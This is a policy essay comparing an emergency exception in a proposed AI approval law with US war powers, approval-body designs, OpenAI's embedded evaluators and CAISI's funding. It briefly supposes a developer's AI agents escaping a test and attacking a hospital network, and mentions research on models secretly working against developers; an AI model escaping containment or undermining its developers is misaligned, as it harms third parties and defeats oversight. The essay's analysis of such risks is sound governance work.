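The software company first tries a cleared model. After six hours it has not found the flaw, and about 300 utilities are down. At 8 am the developer's emergency officer and the software company agree in writing to use the uncleared model. The clause would have let them use it sooner if they had good reason to think the cleared model would fail.

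The developer notifies the approval body by 9 am and runs the model on a copy of the software, using computers that aren't connected to the internet. This reduces the danger that the model attacks anyone else, although the Hugging Face breach showed that a developer can be wrong about whether its systems are isolated. The software company owns the code, so the developer doesn't need separate permission from 4,000 utilities. Each utility can decide whether to install the fix.

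Suppose the model finds the flaw by noon and the software company finishes testing a fix at 8 pm. The intruders could have disabled another 600 utilities by then, but the company might have needed days without the model. The developer must apply for approval by 8 am on Sunday, and officials must answer within 48 hours. If the fix works, the developer can stop using the model on Saturday night. Utilities may need weeks to install the fix, but they don't need the model for that.

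If officials later refuse approval because the developer isolated the model poorly, the fix stays in place, but the developer must stop using the model and repair the isolation. The developer faces no penalty if its mistake was reasonable.

Under a law that covered only release, the developer in this example could also have done the work without an exception, because nobody outside its organization received access to the model. An exception for release matters when defenders need to use the model themselves, for instance because their network data is too sensitive to send to the developer.

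### A rival's launch

Suppose a developer's competitor releases a powerful model on Monday. On Tuesday the developer calls this an emergency and wants to sell its own uncleared model to everyone. It argues that criminals will soon use the competitor's model, and that its customers need a model just as good to defend themselves.

The claim fails because a competitor's release does not trigger the exception and the developer has not identified an attack. Even if it had, the clause would permit only 72 hours of at-cost access for people defending affected systems, not a public launch. This limit matters because a determined lawyer can usually make the facts sound urgent.

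The developer's worry might still be sound. If the competitor's model helps attackers, defenders may need a better model within weeks. The regulator should quickly decide whether to give named defenders access, then conduct an ordinary review before public release. If an attack begins in the meantime, the developer can use the exception to help the victims.

A more careful developer might describe 5,000 ordinary customers as defenders. The law therefore has to allow access only to organisations that are under attack or repairing the affected software. It also has to define testing carefully. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving outsiders a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. If an approval law copied that definition without a limit, a developer could call its customers testers and need neither the licence nor the exception.

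The penalty also has to be large enough. Suppose the model would earn $1 billion a month, so three days of improper sales bring in about $100 million. A fine of $10 million a day would take back only $30 million, while the penalty under the draft clause would be $300 million. A developer that kept its revenue and faced only this larger fine would still profit on average from cheating if the chance of being caught was below one in three. Complete logs and independent inspections raise that chance, so they are as important as the size of the fine.

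### Signs of abuse

The most direct evidence would come from repeating the work after each emergency. An independent laboratory could give a cleared model the same software and ask it to find the same flaw. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it disputed the June export controls. If cleared models solved eight out of ten cases just as quickly, developers would probably be invoking the exception when they didn't need it. The laboratory would have to use models that were cleared and available at the time of the emergency, since a newer one might find the flaw more easily.

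Timing could also reveal abuse. Suppose a developer invokes the clause 12 times in two years, and five of those uses fall within a few days of a competitor's launch. If such days make up 10% of the calendar, chance alone would put about one use on them. The probability of five or more is about 0.4% if the emergencies are independent. That should prompt an investigation, but it wouldn't prove misconduct, because attackers might also become more active when a new model appears.

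Repeated claims about the same weakness would also be a warning. One emergency involving old water software is understandable, but a fourth suggests that the software's owner is relying on emergency help instead of replacing it, much as states kept requesting emergency approval for sulfoxaflor. Regulators should also look for emergency uses that always last the full 72 hours, applications that developers withdraw just before a decision, and emergency users who become paying customers soon afterwards.

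A high approval rate is hard to interpret. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved every application in 2002, which could mean that government lawyers prepared their cases well or that the judges were too lenient. An approval body should therefore publish the reasons for its decisions, with sensitive details removed, and let outside experts check a random sample of cases.

Very low use can also be a bad sign. If serious attacks continue and nobody invokes the clause, defenders may have found cleared models good enough, the procedure may be too slow, or developers may have learned to call emergency work "testing". Congress could make the clause expire after three years unless it votes to renew it. By then, it should have enough logs and inspections to tell these explanations apart.

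## Where the comparison with war powers holds and fails

American war powers work much like an approval law with a defensive exception. Congress must consent before the country goes to war, but the president may act first when an attack leaves no time to ask. A 1973 statute added a duty to report and a time limit. Presidents now start most military operations under the exception, which shows how such a clause can fail.

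### Repelling sudden attacks

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) shows that the idea of a defensive exception is older than the Constitution. Under the Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution replaced, a state needed Congress's consent to go to war, and that consent required the votes of nine of the thirteen states. A state could act alone only if the danger was "so imminent as not to admit of a delay".

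The draft that delegates debated in Philadelphia on 17 August 1787 gave Congress the power to "make" war. Pierce Butler of South Carolina wanted the president to have it, but nobody supported him. Elbridge Gerry replied that he had never expected to hear such a motion in a republic (quoted in Ramsey and Waxman, *Delegating War Powers*, 2023). James Madison and Gerry proposed changing "make" to "declare" so that the president could still repel sudden attacks. The convention agreed, although Roger Sherman worried that the new word narrowed Congress's power too much.

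The phrase about sudden attacks comes from Madison's notes, not the Constitution, so the exception began with no written trigger, time limit or duty to report.

Early presidents usually read the exception for defensive action narrowly. After the ruler of Tripoli declared war in 1801, Thomas Jefferson told Congress he could not go beyond defence without its approval. But his orders to the naval commander, written before he knew of the declaration, had already allowed offensive action if war broke out.

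### Approval after the fact

Abraham Lincoln used the exception on a much larger scale. In April 1861, with Congress out of session, he ordered a blockade of the ports of the rebelling southern states. The navy captured merchant ships, and their owners challenged the captures in court. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four. The majority held that a president facing invasion or rebellion must resist force with force and need not wait for Congress. Congress had approved Lincoln's actions in the summer of 1861, and the majority added that this approval would have made the blockade lawful even if he had lacked the authority to order it.

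In January 1811, Congress had also ratified President Madison's occupation of part of Spanish West Florida, which he had ordered in 1810 while Congress was away. In both cases legislators could not meet quickly, which was a good reason to let the president act first.

James Polk showed how a president could abuse the arrangement. He sent troops into land that Mexico also claimed, Mexican forces attacked them, and in 1846 Congress declared war without knowing the full story. Two years later the House resolved that Polk had begun the war "unnecessarily and unconstitutionally", but by then the war was almost over. Ratification offers little protection if the person seeking it helped to cause the emergency and controls the evidence about it.

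An AI developer could likewise cause the emergency for which it claims a defensive exception. Suppose its agents escape during a test and attack a hospital network, and it uses a stronger, unapproved model to stop them. The law should allow the rescue, since forbidding it would harm the hospital. But the developer's immunity for a reasonable mistake should cover only the rescue, and the approval body should investigate the escape separately.

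### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over Richard Nixon's veto, after years of undeclared war in Vietnam. It set four rules for sending forces into hostilities without Congress's approval:

- The president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance".
- The president must report to Congress within 48 hours.
- The operation must end 60 days after the report is due, unless Congress has declared war or authorised it. The president can take up to 30 more days if troops need them to withdraw safely.
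- Congress can end the operation sooner through a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president can't veto.

NDTV's *Why 60-day War Powers Resolution Deadline Doesn't Constrain Presidents* (2026) explains that Congress also tried to close a loophole by specifying that neither a treaty nor a new military budget counts as approval. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1971 that Congress ratified the fighting in Vietnam by paying for it.

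On paper, the 60-day rule gives Congress the advantage, because an operation has to stop if Congress does nothing. Thomas Eagleton, one of the Resolution's main sponsors, nevertheless turned against the final version, complaining that it would let a president send troops anywhere, for any reason, for 60 to 90 days. The Resolution states that it gives the president no new authority, but Eagleton was largely right about how officials would use it. In 2011 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions bind the executive branch, argued that the reporting rule and the 60-day limit presuppose that the president can deploy forces without Congress's approval.

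### How the exception grew

*INS v. Chadha* (1983), a Supreme Court immigration case, effectively removed one of the four rules. The Court held that Congress can't change people's legal rights without sending a bill or resolution to the president. Most lawyers think this makes the concurrent resolution in the War Powers Resolution unenforceable, although no court has ruled on that. Congress can still order a withdrawal by joint resolution, but the president can veto it. If every member votes, the president can continue the military action with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

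*Chadha* did not affect the 60-day limit, so executive lawyers had to get around it in other ways, mainly by interpreting "war" and "hostilities" narrowly.

In 1994 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) considered whether Bill Clinton could send troops to Haiti without a vote in Congress. It looked at the "nature, scope and duration" of the planned operation and decided that this was not a war in the constitutional sense, partly because Haiti's legitimate government had consented and the plan avoided extreme force. By 2011, when Barack Obama joined the bombing of Libya, the OLC was using a looser test with two parts. The operation had to serve an important national interest, and it could not be a war, which now mostly meant a long operation with serious risk to American personnel. The president decides what counts as a national interest, and the OLC acknowledged in 2018 that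 this gives presidents "a great deal of discretion".

The Libyan campaign passed its 60th day in May 2011. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators in June that the deadline didn't apply because the United States was no longer engaged in "hostilities". He argued that the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the means used were all limited. American aircraft and drones were still carrying out strikes.

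This reading matters more as machines replace soldiers. If hostilities require danger to American personnel, a campaign fought entirely with drones might never count as hostilities, however many people it killed. The Trump administration used a similar argument when the 60-day limit on its strikes against alleged drug boats ran out in late 2025. By June 2026, 64 strikes had killed 210 people.

Executive lawyers have also stretched the idea of an imminent attack. An old test in international law, set out by Daniel Webster as Secretary of State, allows self-defence only when the need is instant and overwhelming. In a 2002 opinion on Iraq, John Yoo of the Office of Legal Counsel argued that timing mattered less in an age of weapons of mass destruction. He weighed the probability of an attack, whether that probability was rising, the harm an attack would do, the alternatives, and whether the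 chance to prevent it would soon pass.

Yoo's reasoning has some force, because waiting for certainty can be fatal, but it puts almost no limit on the exception. A 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people has the same expected number of deaths as a certain attack that kills 10,000, even if the first is years away. A developer could use the same reasoning to argue that a rival's future superintelligence justifies anything today. The draft clause for an AI law rules out that argument by requiring that the harm has begun or that specific evidence shows it will begin within 72 hours.

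Ruhl has counted how often presidents began using force in a new conflict on their own authority. He supports much stronger powers for Congress, and he used his own judgment to decide which linked operations to count as one.

| Period | New uses of force per year without Congress's approval | Share that members of Congress debated |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1972 | 0.58 | 47% |
| Later Cold War | 1.53 | 50% |
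| 1990s | 3.22 | 35% since 1990 |
| Since September 2001 | 1.96 | 35% since 1990 |

These figures show that the War Powers Resolution failed to stop presidents from acting alone. They don't prove that it encouraged them to, because the end of the Cold War and growing concern about terrorism may also have led presidents to act alone. Presidents also have less excuse than Lincoln did, because Congress can now meet within days.

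The system has a better record on major wars. Ramsey and Waxman point out that Congress had authorised every major American war of the previous 60 years, including those in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Until 2026, then, presidents used the exception mostly for smaller operations. But Congress authorised those wars in broad terms. The 2002 Iraq resolution, for example, let George W. Bush use force as he thought necessary and appropriate. Early Congresses seldom let the president decide whether to start a war, and set narrow terms when they did.

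### What happened on day 60 in Iran

On 21 June 2025 Donald Trump ordered the bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites without a vote in Congress. The Senate voted 53 to 47 against a measure to restrain him. On 28 February 2026 he began a much larger campaign, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the outset.

The president described the threat from Iran as imminent. Two days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was about to attack Iran and that Iran would then retaliate against American forces. He also said Iran would have too many missiles and drones in a year or 18 months. The first reason at least concerned an attack officials expected soon, although an ally would have provoked it. The second would justify war against almost any hostile country that was rearming.

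| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The strikes begin |
| 2 March | Trump reports to Congress, which starts the 60-day clock |
| 8 April | A ceasefire pauses most of the fighting |
| 1 May | The 60 days run out |
| 3 June | The House passes a concurrent resolution ordering withdrawal |
| 23 June | The Senate passes it too |
| 24 June | The Senate rejects a binding version |
| 24 September | The Senate rejects another concurrent resolution, 49–50 |
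| 19 November | The Senate rejects a further one, 48–51 |

As the 60-day deadline in the Iran war approached, politicians disagreed about whether it applied. In *Trump is supposed to get Congress' approval when the Iran war hits*, Rimmer (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth believed the ceasefire had paused or stopped the clock. Some Republicans thought the president could take another 30 days. CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* notes that the law allows those extra days only for a safe withdrawal. Senator Adam Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, argued that Trump had never been entitled to the 60 days because Iran had posed no imminent threat.

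Trump then wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated", while a naval blockade continued, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *If Congress Can No Longer Stop an Unauthorized War, Whose Job Is* (2026). Fighting later resumed. In November American forces struck the Iranian island of Qeshm. Weiss's *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump’s authority to launch further Iran strikes* (2026) reports that Washington called the strikes defensive.

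Both chambers of Congress voted in June to halt the Iran war. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, describes this as the first time they had ordered a president to withdraw forces under the 1973 law. Ruhl counts an earlier case, a 1993 resolution on Somalia, but it only repeated a withdrawal date that Clinton had already accepted. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that Trump ignored the June resolution. CBS News reports in *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* that the Republican senator Thom Tillis voted against a similar measure in November because it was "just a statement from Congress".

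If, under Hegseth's argument, a pause can end one operation so that the next starts a new 60-day clock, a president could repeatedly fight for 50 days and stop for a week. The United States would be fighting 88% of the time without reaching day 60. Ronald Reagan's administration did something similar in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, when it gave each clash with Iran its own clock.

The 72-hour limit in the draft clause has the same weakness, because a developer could withdraw its application after 71 hours and declare a new emergency that evening. The limit should therefore cover the total time a developer uses the model against the same attacker or flaw, and allow no more than 72 hours in any 30 days unless the approval body agrees.

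### Why judges rarely decide

Courts could have enforced the 60-day limit but have almost always refused to hear the cases. Sometimes they call the dispute a political question for elected officials to settle. At other times they find that the person suing lacks standing, which requires a concrete injury that the court can trace to the defendant and remedy.

Members of Congress have had little success in suing to stop military action they had not authorised. Eleven of them sued in 1981 over military advisers in El Salvador, and the judge said that Congress as a whole had to act first. In 1990 another judge accepted that a court could in principle stop an unauthorised war against Iraq, but thought it too early to rule. In 1999, twenty-six members sued over the 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia. The courts held that they lacked standing, partly because Congress could have passed a law against the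 campaign. After *Chadha*, however, Congress usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop a war this way, because the president can veto the law, even though the Constitution requires only a majority to start one.

The plaintiffs in the latest case are trying to avoid the standing problem. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* reports that the National Iranian American Council's political arm sued in September 2026 on behalf of members with relatives in Iran. Eight Iranian civilians joined in November. According to Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault*, the plaintiffs asked in December for a ruling without a trial because nobody disputes the main facts. Their harm is much more direct than that of a member of Congress whose vote the president ignored,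 but most similar cases have failed.

Early courts were more willing to rule on war powers, at least when the government had seized someone's property. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court found that a navy captain had acted unlawfully when he captured a vessel on the president's orders, because Congress had authorised only narrower seizures. The *Prize Cases* also began with seized property. These cases are encouraging for AI law because a developer that can't release its model also has a loss that a judge can easily recognise.

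### Setting the two side by side

The strongest reason for the comparison is that starting a war and releasing a dangerous model can both kill people who had no say in the decision. Both are also hard to undo. Troops can come home after 60 days, but nobody could reverse Khamenei's death or the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, and both happened before the first report to Congress was due.

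In both cases, the people who want to act also have the best information. Congress learned about the supposed attack in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 from the administration that wanted authority to respond, and it passed a very broad resolution based on a misleading account. An approval body would similarly depend on the developer's own tests. The draft clause for an AI law requires the owner of the affected system to agree that there is an emergency, and it requires complete logs, while Congress had no comparable safeguards in 1964.

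| Element | War powers | AI approval law | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | Congress votes | An approval body decides | Well, though an agency can meet every day |
| Who acts first | A president with constitutional powers | A company with only the permission the law gives it | Poorly |
| Trigger | A sudden attack | An attack or another urgent harm | Partly, because cyberattacks never stop |
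| Evidence | Intelligence that the executive controls | Tests and logs that the developer controls | Well |
| First report | Within 48 hours | Within an hour | Well, and outsiders need it more |
| Time limit | 60 days, plus 30 to withdraw | 72 hours | Well for hosted models, not at all for published weights |
| Enforcement | Votes, budgets and impeachment | Fines, loss of a licence and court orders | Poorly, to the advantage of AI law |

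A president can argue that the War Powers Resolution intrudes on the constitutional powers of the office. Marco Rubio has called the resolution completely unconstitutional and said that the administration follows it only as a courtesy. A company could challenge a licensing law as a restriction on speech or a taking of its property, but it has no constitutional office whose powers Congress must respect. Congress can therefore define what counts as an emergency, shorten the deadline and make lying about an emergency a crime for which a manager can go to prison.

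This difference disappears when the government itself uses the model. A president who wants AI for defence can claim the same powers as in wartime, which is one reason O'Keefe proposes that Congress approve such systems beforehand.

Internal use of a model is also much harder to detect than a war. Bombing shows up in satellite images, and journalists and the people under attack see it, so Congress would know about most wars without a report. The first report therefore matters more for AI than for war, and a developer has more to gain by not sending it.

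Then there is the problem of constant cyberattack. Countries are seldom invaded, but large companies and government agencies face intruders all the time. Suppose serious attacks arrive at random, 20 times a year, and each allows 60 days of emergency action. If λ is the number of attacks a year and T is the length of each window in years, at least one window is open for a share of the time equal to

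1 − e^(−λT).

With 60-day windows, the exception would apply 96% of the time, in effect replacing the rule. With 72-hour windows, it would apply 15% of the time. The number of attacks behind these figures is invented, but any plausible number for a national cyber agency would also show that 60 days is far too long.

Time limits do nothing once a developer publishes weights, which is why the draft clause never allows publication.

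Finally, American courts routinely review licensing decisions. If an agency refuses a licence, the applicant can usually ask a judge whether the agency followed the law and had evidence for its decision. This protects developers better than the public, because people who fear an approved model may lack standing to sue until it harms them. Judges would then hear many more challenges to refusals than to approvals, which would encourage officials who dislike being sued to approve applications. Congress could reduce the imbalance by letting outsiders take part in approval hearings, as people with an affected interest already can when a nuclear plant applies for a licence.

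### Letting a machine start the fighting

War powers assume that a person decides to use force. The law professor Ashley Deeks questions that assumption in her 2024 paper "Delegating War Initiation to Machines" (discussed in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*). Hypersonic missiles and very fast cyberattacks may persuade governments that humans respond too slowly. Deeks argues that if a government lets an autonomous system decide when to use force, it may in effect have delegated the decision to start a war.

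President Dwight Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent US presidents have let the armed forces carry out offensive cyber operations without seeking approval for each one. These delegations are often secret. They can weaken civilian control, lead to acts the president would not have chosen, and make it hard to find out who made a decision.

Deeks thinks an autonomous system could raise the same problems. One of her examples is a nuclear command system that determines on its own whether an attack is coming and when to launch. In another, a military network responds to an intrusion by triggering software hidden in the attacker's systems, and the software causes physical damage. She wants Congress to pass laws for strong oversight, and asks whether it could at least require presidents to report these delegations.

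One objection is that a machine can't hold delegated authority any more than a landmine can, because the president or general who chose the system and set its rules made the decision in advance. This is convincing for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, but much less so for a system that must work out who attacked, whether the attack was deliberate and how much damage to do in return. The officer who switched on such a system may have had no particular enemy in mind.

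Accepting the objection also leaves Congress with less control. Congress may authorise force in broad terms, the president may pass that authority to a commander, and the commander may leave the choice of target to software. Each step can be lawful even though no elected official decided to fight the country the software targets. If the response takes three minutes, the other side has time to strike back many times before a 48-hour report is due.

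Advance approval for automatic defences on their owner's network would deal with part of this, but Congress should also require a named human to approve anything that causes damage elsewhere. That would slow some counterattacks, but a ten-minute delay seems a minor drawback when a mistaken response could start a war, especially as the automatic defences would keep working in the meantime. Nuclear launch needs an even stricter rule, because no benefit from speed could justify letting software decide alone.

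### Seizing a private model in an emergency

A president might instead want to take over a company's AI. The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and Harry Truman feared the army would run short of weapons. On 8 April he ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. It accepted that commanders have broad powers where the fighting is, but held that these powers do not extend to a labour dispute at home.

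Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the standard guide to presidential power. He sorted cases by what Congress had done, so his categories are easy to apply to AI.

| What Congress has done | Strength of the president's claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the act | Strongest | The Commerce Department halts a model under a statute that allows it |
| Said nothing | Uncertain | The president orders a developer to hand over its weights during an attack |
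| Forbidden the act, expressly or by implication | Weakest | The president halts a model outside the FRONTIER Act's procedure, after Congress has passed the Act |

Truman's seizure belonged in the last row, because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947. The Court's main opinion was stricter than Jackson's and required authority from a statute or the Constitution. Under that opinion, a president who seized a model while Congress was silent would probably lose too.

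The export controls on Anthropic differed from the steel seizure because officials claimed authority from a statute. If the Export Control Reform Act covers people who use a model over the internet, the government was in Jackson's strongest position. If it doesn't, officials had little other authority, since the models were not in a theatre of war. Anthropic might have had a good case, but the controls ended before any court considered it.

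*Youngstown* also shows that courts can rule quickly. The Supreme Court decided the case 55 days after the seizure, whereas the war in Iran went on for more than nine months without a ruling. The companies had clear standing because they had lost control of their own mills. But 55 days would be far too long in a cyberattack. An agency could copy a model's weights within a day of seizing them, and an order to return them would not guarantee that it had deleted every copy.

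Congress should decide in advance what the government may demand. The safest power would let officials require a developer to run its model for named defenders for a few days. The government would pay, and the company would keep the weights. A judge would have to approve any longer period. The government would get the help it needed without acquiring a permanent copy of a dangerous system. Justice Jackson warned in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and officials would have less reason to invent an emergency if they couldn't keep the model afterwards.

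This power would fail if a developer refused to cooperate or had lost control of its systems. In those cases, Congress could allow a real seizure, with a court order within a day and an independent team to hold the weights.

### Which devices to copy

The duty to report has worked better than any other rule in the War Powers Resolution. Presidents sent Congress 105 reports between 1973 and 2019, and Ruhl credits the requirement with making the two branches talk to each other. But only 38 of the reports said that forces were entering actual or imminent hostilities, and many reports were vague about what had happened and how long it would last. An AI law should list the facts a developer must supply, including the model, the systems it can reach and the evidence of an attack. The time limit should start when the developer first runs the model, regardless of how the developer describes the event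 in its report.

Consultation has failed because the law doesn't clearly define it. Presidents often inform a few congressional leaders after giving the order and treat that as consultation. George H.W. Bush complained, fairly, that he couldn't consult 535 strong-willed people. A developer, by contrast, would need to reach only the approval body's duty staff, and the draft clause requires it to notify them but not to wait for permission.

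The rule that an operation must end unless Congress approves it is sound, but the War Powers Resolution relied on the president to obey. Lawmakers could enforce such a rule on AI in a way they can't with an army. A cloud company that hosts the model could issue access keys that expire after 72 hours, and renew them only if the approval body consented. This wouldn't work if the developer owned the computers and controlled the keys, so an inspector would have to check those cases. If a judge extended the emergency use, the order would also have to require the company to renew the keys.

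Congress should not copy the legislative veto. The Supreme Court struck down that device in *INS v. Chadha*, a case about a government agency's decision, so a clause that let both chambers cancel an AI licence without the president's signature would almost certainly be invalid. Congress can lawfully get a similar result by making licences or emergency powers expire on a fixed date. It can also require an agency to report a decision and wait before it takes effect, though this works only for decisions that aren't urgent.

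AI rules should also avoid secret legal opinions. The Office of Legal Counsel reportedly wrote a classified opinion justifying the boat strikes, and the administration hasn't published it. Ruhl wants presidents to attach such opinions to their reports. Any agency that interprets an AI emergency clause should do the same. Officials could remove technical details that would help attackers, but they would rarely need to remove the government's interpretation of a word like "imminent."

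Ruhl also wants a new report every 30 days, which is reasonable for a war but far too infrequent for a model that may run for only three days. A short update every 12 hours would take a developer little work, because its logs would already contain most of the information.

Control over spending is the strongest power Congress has left, because the government can't spend without its approval. Murray reports that Democrats, who take over the Senate in January, are considering using a spending bill to stop the war in Iran. However, members are reluctant to cut off money for troops under fire, and a president can veto a bill that contains conditions. Congress could use this power more easily over the government's own AI. It could fund each contract for one year and forbid spending on any model that had run past its emergency deadline, so an agency that wanted to continue would have to ask Congress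 for approval.

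## Whether an approval body can decide well and in time

An approval body for frontier AI would face new applications every few weeks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median of about seven weeks between changes of the leading model. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all recently released new models, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*.

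Review is still possible at that pace, but it has to be predictable as well as quick. If every developer waited exactly 45 days, customers would get each model 45 days late, but the lead would still change about every seven weeks and no company would lose its place. If one company waited 20 days and its rival waited 120, officials would in effect be choosing the leader.

### Five kinds of approval body

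Congress could give the decision to one official, a commission, a court, private verifiers or government evaluators who work inside the companies.

| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Who tests | Who can be sued | Likeliest form of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single administrator | The president, usually with Senate consent | Taxpayers or a levy on developers | Agency staff | The agency, over its decision | Pressure from the president's circle |
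| Commission | The president and Senate, for staggered terms | Taxpayers or a levy | Commission staff | The commission, over its decision | Long familiarity with a few companies |
| Court | The president and Senate, for life | Taxpayers, plus each side's own costs | Experts for each side | Nobody, but the loser can appeal | Companies that can afford better experts |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from an official list | The developer | The verifier | The verifier, if the law allows it | The verifier's need for repeat business |
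| Government evaluators inside companies | The agency | Taxpayers or a levy | The evaluators, with the company's tools | The government, though it has wide immunity | Friendships and hopes of a job |

A single administrator can decide fastest, but is open to pressure from a president who can dismiss them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the June export controls on Anthropic resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their results apparently had little effect on the decision.

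Commissions spread that power among several people. The NRC, which licenses reactors, has up to five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Members can disagree in public, as in 2012, when the chairman cast the only vote against licensing two reactors in Georgia. But commissions are slower and can deadlock, and a fixed term does not reliably protect members from removal. President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

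A court is the hardest of the five for a president to influence. But judges can't test a model themselves, so they are better suited to appeals and urgent orders than to routine approval.

Companies hire and pay the private verifiers that examine them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests rotating auditors and having someone independent select them. It also argues for government testing instead, because private assessors make sense for cloud services, which are too numerous for the US government to check itself, but are harder to justify for a handful of AI developers. More frequent reviews could eventually justify a mixture of government and private testers.

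A weakness of all five designs is that whoever writes the tests decides what counts as dangerous. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies and use measurements that the companies supply. The institute warns that a neutral law built on such tests would in effect be the industry's own regime. It wants published methods, independent checks and a public body that makes the final decision. Since few people outside the leading laboratories know how to do this work, the agency would also need rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff moved between the agency and the laboratories.

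A sensible law would probably combine several of these designs. Government staff would test models, an administrator would decide ordinary cases, a commission would set standards and hear disputed refusals, and courts would review the result. Developers would pay a levy to the agency, so none would choose or pay its own examiner.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four groups that will work with the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe the terms.

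| Group | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they meet |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it proposed |
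| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI keeps internal |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of these terms are fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

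The access still falls well short of Altman's promise, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to accept them. Mother Jones is harsher, though its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

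Access is of limited use without time to analyze the material. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A government reviewer with 45 days and a model's full training records would have the same problem.

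ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the pilots to its promises under the White House accord. The companies want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and judge whether they are keeping the accord, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The committee will have no legal power to stop a release.

Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would be in a stronger position, because a company couldn't end their contract or limit their questions. They might still grow too close to the people they work beside. The NRC always has inspectors stationed at nuclear plants, but it limits each one to seven years at a site. An AI agency should rotate its evaluators much sooner, perhaps every year, because there are few AI companies and their salaries are tempting.

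### CAISI's money, staff and results

The bills would assign much of this work to CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gives it $10 million a year. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, because the center also has a government loan spread over two years.

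| Funding level | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, 2026 | $10 million |
| The same with half of the loan | $15 million |
| Ceiling for a pending House bill | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited CAISI | $26 million |
| The president's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all of its assigned tasks | $84 million |
| An earlier House draft by Obernolte and Trahan | $100 million |

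The British government's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. CAISI's exact headcount is hard to establish, but its careers page on the website of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes small teams in Washington and San Francisco. CAISI's well-regarded staff includes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

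NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That is roughly 16 a year since the centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The count includes evaluations done after release and does not measure how thorough each one was.

Suppose the law required an agency to review every new model from five developers, and each developer finished one every ten weeks, or 26 models a year in total. If six people spent eight weeks on each model, the agency would need 1,248 weeks of work a year, or about 28 full-time staff working 44 weeks each. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. The reviewers would cost about $10 million a year, which is CAISI's whole appropriation, before the agency bought any computing time or wrote any new tests. Reviews before internal deployment would add to that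 cost.

Besides money, unstable leadership has been a problem at CAISI. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer. His replacement resigned within months. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says that the centre still had no permanent head in November and that its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report that three senior officials would move there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

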